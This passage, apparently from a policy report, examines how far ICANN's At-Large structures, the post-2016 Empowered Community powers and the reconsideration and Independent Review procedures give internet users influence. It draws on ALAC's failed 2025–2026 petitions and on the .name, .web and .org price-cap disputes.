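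Travel funding helps explain why the leaders changed so little. At-Large members are volunteers without company backing, and ICANN then paid for 27 of them to attend each of its three yearly meetings: fifteen ALAC members, ten regional leaders and two liaisons. Mackenzie and colleagues counted about thirty active participants, close to the number of funded places. ICANN may have been funding the people who did the work, or perhaps only people with funding could afford to do it. Either way, almost no funded places remained for newcomers without a post.

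The travel records give a more mixed picture than the complaints. Of 104 people who attended meetings for At-Large between 2003 and 2017, 20 had been to more than eighteen, or over six years' worth. New people did join, alongside a core that stayed for many years. The 2026 selection gives the same impression. Maureen Hilyard, one of the four candidates, had chaired ALAC, as had Alan Greenberg, who led the committee running the process. Another candidate, Sébastien Bachollet, also put himself forward as Europe's delegate to the Nominating Committee. ICANN's *2026 ALAC and RALO Elections, Selections and Appointments Workspace* lists three self-nominated candidates for that place, one of whom withdrew. None of this is improper, and experience is valuable in a body this complicated, but there are few people to choose from.

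Férdeline believed that the dependence on ICANN went deeper. He wrote that ALAC's representatives had consistently sided with the board against the rest of the community in the negotiations over ICANN's independence from the US government, because people do not oppose an organisation that pays their way. Mackenzie and colleagues also examined whether funding had compromised ALAC's advice and found no evidence that it had. Both could be right, since the representatives who get on well with the board may be the ones who stay.

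As a remedy, the reviewers proposed letting any internet user join At-Large directly. Members would gain a vote after about three months' work in an ICANN working group or in outreach. ALAC members would serve at most two two-year terms, and nobody could take more than eighteen funded trips. At-Large would close its internal working groups, most of which dealt with procedure. The Nominating Committee would vet candidates for the board, and a random draw would pick the winner.

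ALAC supported individual membership but rejected most of the other proposals. It replied that nobody had explained why the right to vote for regional leaders would attract people to long, technical discussions held mostly in English. It said that newcomers learned the work in the internal groups, and that a random draw would treat candidates as interchangeable when the point was to find someone who shared At-Large's outlook. It also argued that the board had a conflict of interest in telling At-Large how to choose a director.

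The reviewers kept their main proposals in the final version. They thought the changes fairly small, but ICANN's *At-Large Review Recommendations Feasibility Assessment & Implementation Plan* (2017) records that At-Large disagreed. According to ICANNWiki's *Second ALAC Organizational Review*, the board questioned ALAC about each rejected proposal, and in June 2018 it approved ALAC's own plan, admitting that this departed significantly from the reviewers' advice.

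ALAC was right that a board should not design the method for choosing one of its own overseers, but direct election by members would have met that objection. The reviewers had considered direct election before settling on the draw. The people who held the posts largely wrote the reforms that applied to them.

### Does an advisory committee need voters?

Wendy Seltzer, a law professor, had served for three years on ICANN's interim At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) when she wrote about the Vancouver meeting. She complained that interested individuals could not take part directly, but had to form an organisation, join it to others and help elect a committee whose statements might go unread. Meanwhile, ICANN cited ALAC as proof that users were represented. Seltzer would rather see the committee disbanded than used as "window-dressing".

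Individual membership has since addressed part of this complaint. But a participant from ICANN's domain-name organisation told Mackenzie and colleagues that it was still easier for an unaffiliated person to join other policy groups than to join ALAC.

The disagreement is partly about how much users can reasonably be asked to do. Seltzer's *How to Listen to the Individual Internet User*, a second post from December 2005, pointed out that users have many small interests in ICANN's decisions, while companies have a few large ones. Mueller replied in the comments that voting was the obvious solution, since it takes little effort and people can ignore the subject until something makes them angry. Westlake Consulting ended its review unsure whether enough of the world's 1.4 billion users cared to take part, but it was asking about participation through ALAC, which takes far more effort than voting.

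Defenders of ALAC say advice does not need a mandate. BTW Media compares ALAC's fifteen seats with about six billion people online and concludes that no committee could mirror them. On this view, an adviser earns trust by giving good reasons, being honest about whom it consulted and noticing effects on users that specialists miss. Sebastian Ricciardi, an ALAC member who answered Seltzer in 2005, added that people can be heard without getting their way.

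This is a good defence of having an advisory committee, and few critics would object to one that claimed to be nothing more. But it is a poor reply to Seltzer, who objected to ICANN offering the committee as a substitute for representation. The defence also sets a standard that ALAC has not always met. Members of other groups told Mackenzie and colleagues that ALAC's advice was often shallow, yet its leaders could produce a firm position at very short notice, which left little time to consult anyone.

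Criticism still comes from inside At-Large. Leibovitch (2025), a participant from Toronto, wrote on its mailing list that nobody ever raised ICANN's model as a good example in high-level consultations on internet governance. He prefers the arrangement in aviation, where a treaty organisation of governments works alongside a separate industry association. When he proposed it in 2024, another member asked whether airline passengers had anything like At-Large's seat on the board. The question was fair, because an aviation system can be safe without giving passengers any power over it.

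### How much influence does At-Large give users?

At-Large gives users less choice over their representatives than the election did, but it has lasted longer. At-Large Structures can replace their region's ALAC members every two years, and most survey respondents considered those votes democratic. But the five ALAC members the Nominating Committee appoints do not depend on users for their seats, and no ordinary user votes for the At-Large director.

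ALAC has more influence over the agenda than the directors elected in 2000 had, because it can formally raise a subject and keep returning to it for years. The blogger can speak in a working group, but she cannot make ALAC take up her complaint, and more recruitment would do little to change that.

Users have almost no voting power. The board can decline ALAC's advice, ALAC's liaisons cannot vote, and users' one director out of sixteen cannot decide anything alone. This does not count ALAC's share in the joint powers created in 2016.

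ICANN has given users far more resources through At-Large than through anything else it has offered them. In 2017 At-Large had the equivalent of six full-time staff, compared with seven and a half for the much larger domain-name organisation, and it often had interpretation into seven languages at meetings. ICANN's *At-Large Regional Leadership Workspace* lists funds for regional outreach in 2026, and ICANN will host an At-Large summit in Lisbon in March 2027. But ICANN controls the money, so users depend for funding on the organisation they are meant to watch.

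Because ALAC's role is advisory, users have no remedy when the board ignores them, and they have little recourse against ALAC either. ICANN has an ombudsman who investigates complaints of unfair treatment, but in 2008 Westlake Consulting was still asking the board or ALAC to deal with anything left unresolved from two ombudsman reports with case numbers from 2005 and 2006.

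## Did the 2016 transition give users power over ICANN?

Before 2016, ICANN's board could ignore ALAC's advice but not the US government, which held a contract over the most sensitive part of ICANN's work. When the government decided to give up that contract, the groups that make up ICANN demanded new legal powers to replace it, and ALAC received a share of those powers.

### What Washington held and why it let go

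The contract covered the IANA functions, the clerical and technical tasks central to the naming system, such as keeping the root zone file. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, first awarded the contract to ICANN in 2000. If a country wanted a new operator for its national domain, ICANN checked the request, NTIA confirmed that ICANN had followed its procedures, and VeriSign edited the file.

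NTIA could also give the work to someone else. In March 2012 it rejected every bid for the next contract, including ICANN's, and ICANN won it in July only after a second round of bidding. In a separate 2009 agreement, ICANN had promised the Commerce Department that teams drawn from its community would regularly review its accountability. Users had no say in any of this, and most of them lived in countries to which NTIA did not answer, but ICANN did risk losing the contract.

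The US government had called its role temporary since the White Paper of 1998. The role became harder to defend abroad in 2013, when Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American surveillance. That October the leaders of ICANN and other technical bodies called for a faster move to global control. On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand its role to the "global multistakeholder community", in which business, governments, technical experts and civil society would share decisions. The agency said it would not accept a plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in charge.

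### Powers as a condition of the handover

Without the contract, no outsider could discipline a board that broke its own bylaws, and in 2002 the board had amended those bylaws to abolish the users' elected seats. Many in the community therefore wanted new safeguards in place before the US government gave up its role.

ICANN's staff first tried to organise that discussion themselves. CircleID's *Accountability Reconsideration Request Filed with ICANN Board* (2014) describes a process in which four experts, including the head of NTIA, would choose the advisers to a coordinating group. Opponents called it staff-imposed and formally asked the board to reconsider. ICANN's community then formed its own working group, and the people planning the handover made their plan conditional on its proposals.

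In August 2015 the working group proposed giving ICANN a single legal member, through which the community's groups would act together. Under California law a member has broad rights, including the right to bring the kind of lawsuit the board had feared in 1999. The board objected again, arguing that the model was untested and could destabilise ICANN.

The final plan of February 2016 made the community a "sole designator" instead. BTW Media explains that a designator can select and remove directors but lacks a member's full set of rights. According to its *ICANN's Articles Without Members*, the bylaws supplied some of the missing rights, such as inspecting records. Because bylaws can be changed, the plan classed the important rights as "fundamental" and barred the board from changing them without the community's approval. Under either plan, ALAC would have acted for individual users, who would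 not have become members themselves.

On 28 September 2016 the attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued to stop the handover. They argued that the government was giving away public property without congressional approval, and that ICANN might restrict speech once U.S. oversight ended. Their concern about who would restrain ICANN was reasonable, but they would have left that role to a government that most of the world's users could not vote for. A federal judge in Texas refused to intervene on 30 September, and the contract expired that night. The IANA functions passed to a new ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), and the community's powers took effect on 1 October.

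### Five groups and nine powers

The new legal body, the Empowered Community, is a California non-profit association under ICANN's bylaws. It consists of five groups, known as decisional participants: the supporting organisations for addresses, country-code names and generic names, plus ALAC and the Governmental Advisory Committee. Each group has one vote at the final stage, however many people it represents.

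Each group sends a representative to the Empowered Community Administration, which passes on notices and counts decisions. The five representatives must follow their groups' instructions. A former representative told Domain Incite, a news site on the domain name industry, that they had extremely limited power as individuals.

The bylaws list nine powers. The groups decide most of them jointly, and a joint decision fails if more than one group objects.

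| Power | Groups needed to reach a forum | Groups needed to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint directors | No forum | None: the community must accept every nominee |
| Remove a director whom the Nominating Committee chose | 2 | 3 |
| Remove a director whom one group chose | That group alone | Three-quarters of that group |
| Recall the whole board except the president | 3 | 4 |
| Reject budgets, operating plans and strategic plans | 2 | 4 |
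| Reject a standard bylaw amendment | 2 | 3 |
| Approve changes to fundamental bylaws or the articles of incorporation, or a sale of nearly all ICANN's assets | Forum follows the board's proposal | 3 |
| Reject certain decisions about how PTI is governed | 2 | 4 |
| Make the board look again at its rejection of certain recommendations on the IANA functions | 2 | 4 |
| Start a reconsideration request or an independent review | 2 | 3 |
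| Enforce these rights, including in court | No forum | A right to enforce, with no separate threshold |

The table has eleven rows because the bylaws list appointing and removing directors as one power. They also let the community start mediation if the board defies one of its decisions, at the request of any group that supported the decision. ICANN's web page *Empowered Community* lists the powers differently, with the right to inspect records and demand investigations ninth, in place of enforcement.

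Suppose a volunteer in Nairobi thinks ICANN's next budget cuts too much from translation. She has 21 days from when the community receives notice of the budget to get one of the five groups to accept her petition. Her petition must rest on an issue that someone raised in the public comment period. If ALAC accepts the petition, it has seven more days to find a second group to support it, or the process ends.

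If a second group joins, ICANN convenes a forum within 21 days, where anyone interested may discuss the petition with directors and staff, but no decision is made. The five groups then have another 21 days to support the petition, object or abstain, and a group that does not answer counts as abstaining. The whole process can take about ten weeks. If four groups support the petition, ICANN has to run on a caretaker budget based on its current operations.

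### How likely is a coalition?

A simple model shows how much the thresholds matter. Suppose that ALAC supports an action and that each of the other four groups is equally likely to support it or stay silent. Those four groups can then respond in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely ways.

If a power needs four supporters, at least three of the other groups must support its use. Exactly three do in four of the sixteen cases, and all four do in one, so the action succeeds in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. If a power needs three supporters, only two of the other groups must support its use. That adds the six cases in which exactly two do, so the action succeeds in 11 of 16, or 69%.

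In reality the groups do not decide independently. They sit through the same consultations, read one another's statements and often settle their positions before the board votes. A scandal could turn them all against the board at once, whereas a complaint that matters mainly to users might move none of them. Some groups also have standing habits, and governments often abstain because they find it hard to agree on a common position. The odds change a great deal with the assumptions:

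| Assumption about the other four groups | Chance when four supporters are needed | Chance when three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each is equally likely to support or stay silent | 31% | 69% |
| Each is equally likely to support, stay silent or object | 11% | 33% |
| Governments always abstain, and the other three are equally likely to support or stay silent | 13% | 50% |
| All four act together, and are equally likely to support or stay silent | 50% | 50% |

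The last row shows that the thresholds would make no difference if the other groups always agreed with one another. ALAC's chances would then depend only on whether those groups shared its complaint.

Even if ALAC and the governments agree, they need one supporting organisation to join them to reject a bylaw amendment, and two to reject a budget. Of the supporting organisations, only the one for generic names includes non-commercial users, who share it with the companies that ICANN's contracts regulate. Users' formal power therefore depends on persuading groups in which industry has a large part.

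### The delayed reviews and the first petition

ALAC tested the system over ICANN's reviews of its own accountability. After the transition, the bylaws required these reviews every five years. The third ended in 2020. Murphy, who writes Domain Incite, reported that the board postponed the fourth for a year and then, in May 2025, postponed it indefinitely. The board asked the chief executive to work on a new programme of reviews instead. The argument for delay was that volunteers spent so much time examining ICANN that little else got done.

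On 19 June 2025, ALAC filed a petition asking the community to demand reconsideration of three decisions. NRO's *Community Reconsideration Petition from ALAC to the Empowered Community Administration* (2025), a notice from the regional bodies that hand out internet addresses, lists them as the continued delay, the order to design a new programme, and the plan for a community discussion of reviews. This kind of petition needed support from only one other group within 21 days.

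ALAC got no support for its attempt, the first by any group to use the community's powers against a board decision. *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails* (Murphy 2025) describes only one clear refusal, from the country-code organisation, which said the cycle of reviews was broken and the community should first decide how many reviews it needed and what for. The generic-names organisation's council had a motion not to support ALAC but postponed the vote until August, after the deadline. The address organisation and the governments took no public position.

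The country-code organisation had a reasonable case, since a fourth review might have achieved little while work from the third was unfinished. Avri Doria, a former ICANN director, replied in a comment on Murphy's article that the fourth review team could itself have repaired the review system, because that was one of its jobs. Doria thought the real issue was that nobody outside a review can control it. That is the stronger point for users, because although a new system designed under the chief executive may be better, the people under review will have had more influence over it.

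### The second petition

In May 2026 the board approved the transitional article, the bylaw amendment that pauses the reviews while the community discusses how to replace them. It counted as a standard amendment, so the community could reject it if the rejection had three supporters.

ICANN's *ALAC filing a Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) records that ten of ALAC's fifteen members voted to file a petition, two voted against, one abstained and two did not vote. ALAC delivered the notice on 1 June. Wheeler (2026) explains in *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period and Draft Rejection Process Termination* that ICANN's staff had recalculated the deadline three days earlier and postponed it from 31 May. Without that change, the notice might have been too late. Three weeks is a short time for a volunteer committee spread across five regions to notice a decision, debate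 it, vote and draft a legal document.

ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) argued that the amendment would legalise a delay that already broke the bylaws. It calculated that a two-year pause and a 90-day grace period could keep the fourth review from starting for 27 months, and that the review would then take about a year. The next findings would arrive around September 2029, more than nine years after the last ones. ALAC called this the earliest date, but it assumes the longest permitted pause, so it is closer to a worst case. ALAC also complained that ICANN was prioritising a new round of domain endings, which would bring in money, over reviews its bylaws required.

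In his appeal to the other groups, ALAC's chair went further, suggesting that "remaining in breach" might be better than changing the rules in this way (Zuck, 2026, *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission*). While ICANN is in breach, people can point to the rule it is breaking, but once it amends the rule, the same delay is lawful.

The other groups had until 8 June to respond, and none supported ALAC.

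- The address organisation asked its regional communities for their views through mailing lists. According to NRO's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026), no one wrote in support, so it declined.
- The council of the generic-names organisation voted against joining. Chew (2026), in *GNSO Council has not supported the ALAC Rejection Action Petition*, told ALAC that several groups on the council agreed with some of its concerns, though not strongly enough to vote for it.
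- The country-code organisation's council met on 7 June and declined, as its chair confirmed in a letter (Reynoso 2026, *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission*).
- The governments' committee gave no support before the deadline.

Comments sent to the country-code council explain its refusal best. In a message included in ICANN's *ALAC Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), Chris Disspain recalled that the council had thought the amendment unnecessary but was happy to go along with those who wanted it. The country-code group had also helped to start the delay. In ICANN's *Feedback on ALAC's Rejection action petition* (2026), Jordan Carter said he sympathised with ALAC in principle but hoped the council would refuse, "given we instigated this deferral".

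Carter wanted the community to focus on finishing its discussion of the review system quickly. A speaker at ICANN's *At-Large Welcome Session* (2026), held on the day of the deadline, said that the recommendations were getting closer to a final version. That gave some reason for patience, but ALAC pointed out that nobody could guarantee that the community would agree on them, the board would adopt them, or ICANN would carry them out in time.

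On 9 June the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) certified that the process had ended. The notice recorded only that the deadline had passed, so Zuck's name was among the five at the bottom. The petition never reached a forum, so the five groups never discussed it together with the board.

If each of the four other groups had an even chance of supporting ALAC, all four would withhold support in only one attempt in 16, and in two attempts in a row only one time in 256. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they make even odds hard to believe.

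### Are the powers empty, or do they deter?

The community has used its power to approve changes without difficulty. It held its first forum in June 2017 to discuss moving responsibility for reconsideration requests to a new board committee (Digital Watch, *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments*, 2017). In July 2026 the Empowered Community Administration certified changes to fundamental bylaws on the IANA functions (*Empowered Community Approval Notice*, 2026). BTW Media reports that four groups supported these changes and the governments abstained. The board had proposed the change in both cases, so they are little evidence of how the community would act in a conflict.

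The Empowered Community has not used its power to reject. In the same weeks as ALAC's petition, it could also have challenged the annual budgets and plans for ICANN and for the IANA functions, and ICANN's new five-year plan. Wheeler reported no petition against any of them. On 2 June, the Empowered Community Administration closed the petition period for the IANA budget and wrote that no group had received a petition.

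Critics can reasonably call these powers empty, since no group tried to use one against the board for almost nine years after the transition, and both attempts since then failed at the first step that required another group's support. But the powers would also be rarely used if they worked as a deterrent. A board that fears losing a vote on its budget will change the budget beforehand, and the public may never learn why. BTW Media notes that NTIA hoped the community would rarely, if ever, need these powers, and concludes that the public record cannot settle whether they are effective.

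The record of the reviews suggests that the powers did not worry the board much on a subject where ALAC stood alone. A threat deters a board only if the board thinks someone might carry it out. By May 2026 the board had seen ALAC fail to find one ally, and it approved the amendment. ALAC said that few, if any, of its recommendations appeared in the final text. One small sign of restraint is that the board changed the rule openly, through a process that gave its opponents a chance to stop it.

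These powers probably do more against a threat to several groups at once. In 2002 the board could remove the users' elected directors by its own vote. It cannot remove ALAC from the Empowered Community alone, because changing the list of participants requires three groups to approve and no more than one to object, so ALAC and one ally could block the change. The other four groups could still vote ALAC out together, but each would set a precedent for its own removal.

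The high thresholds also have a good justification. Rejecting a budget or dismissing a board could disrupt a system that billions of people rely on, and one well-organised group should not be able to do that. This argument is much weaker for the rule that a petitioner must find an ally before a forum can be held, since a forum decides nothing. BTW Media suggests holding a hearing at this stage and asking every group for a written answer. ALAC's petitions might still have failed, but the other groups would have had to explain their positions.

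### What a one-fifth share gives users

Users gained the most on *choice*. An individual can now petition the At-Large community to remove the director it nominated, and the community can do so by a three-quarters majority under its own procedures, without any other group's consent. Voters in 2000 had no such power over the directors they elected. ALAC's representative in the Administration must also follow ALAC's instructions, unlike a director. However, three-quarters of the board, or twelve directors, can remove any director, including the one users chose, without giving a reason, and the bylaws require the community to consent "without deliberation".

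ALAC has gained some power over the *agenda*. It can put a formal objection before the other groups and start a deadline, which is more than it could do with advice. But the objection has to fit one of the nine powers. The blogger who thinks her .com name costs too much cannot use any of them, because the community has no power to reject ICANN's contracts with registries. The bylaws also bar claims that the terms of contracts in force on 1 October 2016, or of their renewals, exceed ICANN's mission.

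ALAC, which represents users, has a vote equal to that of the governments or the generic-names organisation. On its own, that vote is only enough to remove the At-Large director. With the support of one other voting body, ALAC can block a change to the fundamental bylaws, and with two it can overturn an amendment to the ordinary bylaws.

The transition did little to increase users' resources. The Empowered Community has no staff and may not own property, and its legal address is ICANN's own office. ICANN's staff drafted the notice that ended ALAC's petition and planned to send it unless a representative objected. The rules required that outcome, but a petitioner who wanted help with legal strategy would have to find it elsewhere. Access to information is also narrow. When the operator of .org was up for sale, the address organisation asked for records on how ICANN would decide whether to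 approve the deal. Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal* reports that ICANN's general counsel refused, saying that such requests covered only financial records and minutes.

The community's remedies are strong once a coalition exists. The community can start an independent review or sue ICANN, which has promised not to dispute the community's legal standing as a body. It can also void a bylaw amendment by a valid vote to reject it. In 2025 ALAC could point to a rule with a fixed timetable that ICANN had missed, but it could not use these remedies without another group's support. A year later the board had changed the rule.

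## Can people who object to an ICANN decision get it reversed?

The Empowered Community can act only when several groups agree, but a single person or company can use two other procedures. They can ask ICANN's board to reconsider a decision, or they can start an Independent Review Process (IRP), an arbitration in which outside panellists decide whether ICANN broke its own bylaws or articles of incorporation. Anyone who qualifies for either procedure is entitled to a ruling, unlike someone who submits a public comment.

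### Asking the board to reconsider

Under ICANN's bylaws, anyone harmed by a decision can ask for reconsideration within 30 days. The request can be up to 25 pages long and must show that the board or staff contradicted ICANN's mission or policies, ignored important information, or relied on false information. ICANN's ombudsman usually gives an opinion, a committee of the board makes a recommendation, and the full board decides within 135 days. ICANN normally charges nothing. But the board is judging its own organisation's decisions, and people can't request reconsideration just because they think a decision was unwise.

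Requests to reverse an ICANN decision almost always fail, according to Murphy's *"Time to lawyer up…" Anger grows over Verisign's .name bloodbath* (2026). Some fall outside the procedure. In 2024 a registrant who had lost a domain name to Meta asked ICANN to overturn the arbitrators' ruling. Murphy gave the request no chance, because ICANN takes no responsibility for such rulings, even though its contracts oblige registrants to accept the arbitration.

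The most encouraging case for individual users concerns .name, an ending for personal names that VeriSign runs. The registry used to sell mainly three-part names, such as john.smith.name, along with matching email addresses, and kept the shared part, smith.name, for itself. In April 2026 VeriSign asked ICANN for permission to end both services for existing and new customers. Doytchin Spiridonov, who works for a Bulgarian registrar and held three of these names, counted 22,288 names that would disappear and filed a request. ICANN approved the plan on 28 July anyway. Fessenden (2026) noted in the approval letter that a request was still pending.

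VeriSign planned to offer the shared parts to new buyers later. Neil Fraser, a software developer who filed for himself and nine others, warned that whoever bought the shared part of his domain name could recreate the email address he had used for 25 years and use it to get into his bank and tax accounts. Patrik Fältström, who had held stupid.domain.name since 2001, did not mind VeriSign ending new sales but objected to losing a name he still used.

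Spiridonov's request was heading for rejection. The ombudsman and the board's committee both found that ICANN had known about the 22,000 names when it approved the plan, so it had not overlooked anything. In effect, knowingly accepting the harm made ICANN's decision harder to challenge.

But more people kept filing requests. ICANN had nine by late October, when it combined them, according to CircleID's *Verisign Reverses Plan to Eliminate Existing .name Domains and Email Services*. On 5 November VeriSign withdrew its plan, and four days later ICANN cancelled the approvals. Existing customers can keep their names as long as at least one registrar still supports them. The German newsletter Domain Brief reports in *Verisign will bestehende .name-Registrierungen auf der dritten Ebene doch weiter betreuen* that the board had still not ruled on the requests.

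The registrants therefore got most of what they wanted from VeriSign, and nothing yet from the board. Their requests probably helped by putting the objections on a public record and keeping the matter open while supporters wrote in. If VeriSign had held firm, the board might well have followed its committee. Fältström, the best-known objector, was also unusually well placed because he had chaired ICANN's security committee. Fraser's group is closer to ordinary users, and its grievance was serious and easy to explain.

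### Asking outside arbitrators

Under the Independent Review Process (IRP), a panel judges complaints instead of the board. ICANNWiki traces the idea to March 1999, but ICANN's first attempt to fill a panel had failed by 2002. In its bylaws, ICANN now promises "meaningful, affordable and accessible expert review" of its actions.

The longest dispute is over the right to run a new domain ending, .web, which ICANN auctioned in 2016. Nu Dot Co won with a bid of $135 million, which VeriSign had secretly supplied, as Domain Incite's *web could be a huge payday for Verisign* recounts. The runner-up, Afilias, complained that VeriSign had got around ICANN's rules for applicants.

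Any person, company or group can file a claim, but only if ICANN's alleged breach directly caused them harm. Afilias could point to an auction it had lost, but a user who thinks a decision is bad for the internet in general has no such harm to show. The process also excludes disputes over national domain endings and numerical addresses.

The claimant and ICANN usually hold private talks first. These are voluntary, but a claimant who does not take part in good faith and then loses must pay ICANN's reasonable legal costs. If the talks fail, the claimant files with the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, which administers the cases. The claimant and ICANN each choose one panellist, and those two choose a third.

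The panel looks at the facts afresh, but it must leave the board's business judgements alone if they were reasonable. It can declare that ICANN broke its rules, and it can recommend that ICANN suspend a decision in the meantime. The bylaws do not list cancelling a contract or awarding a domain ending among the panel's powers.

This limit decided the .web case. According to Afilias's announcement, the panel found unanimously in May 2021 that ICANN had failed to deal fairly and openly with the complaints about VeriSign. But the panel left ICANN to decide whether VeriSign had broken the auction rules. *IRP Panel Sanctions Afilias*, a CircleID post (2021) that sides with VeriSign, says that Afilias asked the panel to reconsider and that the panel penalised it for doing so.

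In 2023 the board decided against Afilias's successor, Altanovo, which then prepared a second case. CircleID's *Will Altanovo's Maneuvering Continue to Delay* (2023), another post on VeriSign's side, predicted that the only result would be more delay. Altanovo withdrew the case in July 2026, and that month VeriSign (2026) announced that .web had entered the root under its control, after a settlement on confidential terms. Domain Incite infers that VeriSign paid Altanovo to drop the case. If so, Altanovo got a payment through the IRP, but not .web.

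Under ICANN's bylaws, a panel should decide within six months. The first .web review took more than two years, and a claimant cannot bring a case about the delay.

The panel costs a claimant little. ICANN pays the panellists and the administrative costs, and under procedures that ICANN (2024) drafted, it refunds or waives the filing fee. But each side pays its own lawyers, and Murphy puts the usual legal bill at high six or seven figures in dollars. A winner normally cannot recover that money, because a panel can make the loser pay the other side's fees only if the losing claim or defence was frivolous or abusive. BTW Media's *IRP Awards and the Cost of Making ICANN Listen* lists language and years of delay as other factors that determine who gets a ruling. The proceedings are in English, though a claimant who needs translation can have it.

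### What the 2016 reforms added

Before the stewardship transition, ICANN maintained that declarations by its Independent Review Process (IRP) panels were only advice. The bylaws its board adopted in May 2016 made the IRP binding arbitration. The board must say publicly whether it will comply with a ruling and why, and a claimant can go to court if it refuses. Reviews cover the actions of ICANN's staff as well as its board.

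The Empowered Community gained the right to bring its own cases. It does not have to prove harm, because the bylaws treat it as affected by everything ICANN does. ICANN must pay for the community's lawyers and experts and, if the community wins, comply within 30 days. These terms solve most of the problems an individual claimant faces, but three of the community's five groups must support a case. As of May 2024, when the generic-names council discussed the idea, the community had never brought one.

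The bylaws had also promised a standing panel, a permanent pool of trained arbitrators, for more than a decade. ICANN named the first twelve members on 23 September 2024 (ICANN, 2024), and the arbitration centre, ICDR, now tells parties to choose from them (*IRP Standing Panel*). A committee drawn from ICANN's community selected the candidates and the board confirmed them. Members serve for five years, and ICANN can remove them only for causes such as fraud or corruption. Domain Incite noted that one member was African and the rest were North American or European, with none from Asia or Latin America.

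Panels have ruled against ICANN often enough to show that it does not control them. ICANN pays the members of this pool, but governments pay judges too, and fixed terms give the members some protection. The rules of procedure are harder to defend, because the law firm writing them, Jones Day, also represents ICANN in these cases.

### Winning a ruling and getting the result

Claimants filed more than twenty cases in the sixteen years to 2024, and Domain Incite described ICANN's win-to-loss ratio as "not great". The table covers eight of these cases, including the best known.

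| Claimant | Aim | Ruling | Costs | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM Registry | To run .xxx | Won, 2010 | ICANN bore the panel's costs | ICANN approved .xxx in 2011 |
| DotConnectAfrica | To run .africa | Won, 2015 | ICANN bore the panel's costs | ICANN resumed its evaluation, then rejected the application again |
| Dot Registry | To run .inc, .llc and .llp | Won, 2016 | ICANN had to pay about $235,000 | ICANN still refused |
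| Gulf Cooperation Council | To stop .persiangulf | Won, 2016 | ICANN had to pay $107,924 | The ending has not entered the root |
| Amazon | To run .amazon | Won, 2017 | ICANN bore the panel's costs | ICANN approved .amazon in 2019 |
| Afilias, later Altanovo | To run .web | Won in part, 2021 | ICANN bore the panel's costs on that part | VeriSign got .web |
| Namecheap | To bring back price caps on .org and .info | Won in part, 2022 | ICANN repaid an amount the panel set | The caps did not return |
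| GCCIX | To run .gcc | Lost, 2025 | ICANN asked for its costs | GCCIX appealed |

Seven of the eight claimants won at least in part, and three of those (ICM Registry, Amazon and the Gulf Cooperation Council) got the result they wanted. The claimants were six companies, a trust and an association of governments, with no individual users among them.

In all three successful challenges, ICANN could give the winner what it wanted without taking an ending from anyone who already had it. ICM Registry and Amazon were the only applicants for theirs. The Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab states, objected to an application for .persiangulf by a company called Asia Green because, as ICANN (2015) summarised its argument, the Arab nations on the Gulf prefer another name for it. The three panellists, Reed, Sabater and van den Berg (2016), ruled that ICANN had broken its rules in handling the application.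 They recommended that the board take no further action on it, according to the board's resolution (ICANN, 2018), and ICANN could follow that advice simply by not signing a contract.

Most of the claimants who won a ruling but not the result they wanted had rivals, so a ruling that ICANN had behaved badly did not settle who should have the domain ending. Other companies wanted .africa, .web and Dot Registry's endings, and Namecheap was challenging contracts that ICANN had already signed with someone else.

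Whether a ruling was binding seems to have mattered less. In 2010 ICANN considered the .xxx declaration advisory, but the board still approved the domain the next year. The .web and Namecheap rulings came after the 2016 reforms had made rulings binding, but neither claimant got the outcome it sought.

### The price of a .org name

Namecheap's case is the most relevant to ordinary users because it concerned the price of domain names held by charities, clubs and families. Public Interest Registry, a non-profit, runs .org. Until 2019, its contract and the one for .info limited price increases to 10% a year. ICANN proposed to renew both contracts without the caps, which would bring them into line with those for almost all other endings.

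The objection was about people who already held domain names. Someone choosing a first domain name can avoid an expensive ending, but a charity that has printed its .org address on leaflets for fifteen years cannot easily change it. The .name registrants faced the same problem. Fraser told ICANN that he could not list every account he had opened with his email address.

ICANN asked for public comments, and by BTW Media's count it received more than 3,200 on .org and 514 on .info. Domain Incite describes the reaction as "huge public outrage". These numbers are very large for ICANN, but they partly reflect how well the opponents organised, so they do not prove what most .org holders thought. On 3 June 2019 ICANN staff published reports saying that it would consider the comments. At the end of that month ICANN signed the new contracts without the caps.

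Namecheap, a registrar for .org and .info, first tried to settle with ICANN. It filed for independent review on 25 February 2020, according to CircleID's *Removal of Price Caps for .ORG and .INFO Found Improper by IRP* (2023). In December 2022, nearly three years later, the panel ruled that ICANN had broken its bylaws because its board had avoided making the decision itself and ICANN had not been open enough about the process.

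The remedy was much weaker. The panel said it could not cancel the signed contracts or order the caps back. Instead, it made seven recommendations, including that ICANN hire an economist, decide whether the caps should return and, if so, discuss them with the two operators. In January 2023 the board acknowledged the ruling and repaid the costs the panel had set.

A year later Namecheap sued in Los Angeles, complaining that ICANN had largely ignored the recommendations. ICANN replied that it was not required to follow them. During the case, ICANN received its economist's reports, and in November 2024 its board decided to keep the contracts without price controls, according to its *Board Activities and Meetings* page. In February 2025 the court confirmed that the panel's findings were valid. But that summer it refused to order ICANN to negotiate with the operators, because ICANN had considered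 the recommendations and there was nothing left to enforce.

Namecheap had also started a second review, but its lawyer wrote to the arbitration centre on 26 November 2025 to end it, with each side paying its own costs (Petillion, 2025). Murphy's *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps* (2026) describes this as giving up, though Namecheap kept the right to file again.

Removing the price caps has so far cost registrants very little money, though it has left them without protection against future increases. The price of .org has not gone up since 2019. The price of .info rose 75%, from $10.84 to $19, in six increases between 2019 and January 2025. Commenters had feared rises like this, but the old rule would have allowed nearly the same total, since six increases of 10% would have taken the price to $10.84 × 1.1⁶ = $19.20. One of the actual increases, at just over 11%, would have broken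 the old limit.

### The sale that ICANN refused

In November 2019, a few months after the price caps ended, the Internet Society agreed to sell Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, an investment firm, for about $1.1 billion. Domain Incite says the decision on the caps led to the bid. This is plausible because a registry that can raise its prices freely is worth more to an investor, but the timing alone does not prove it.

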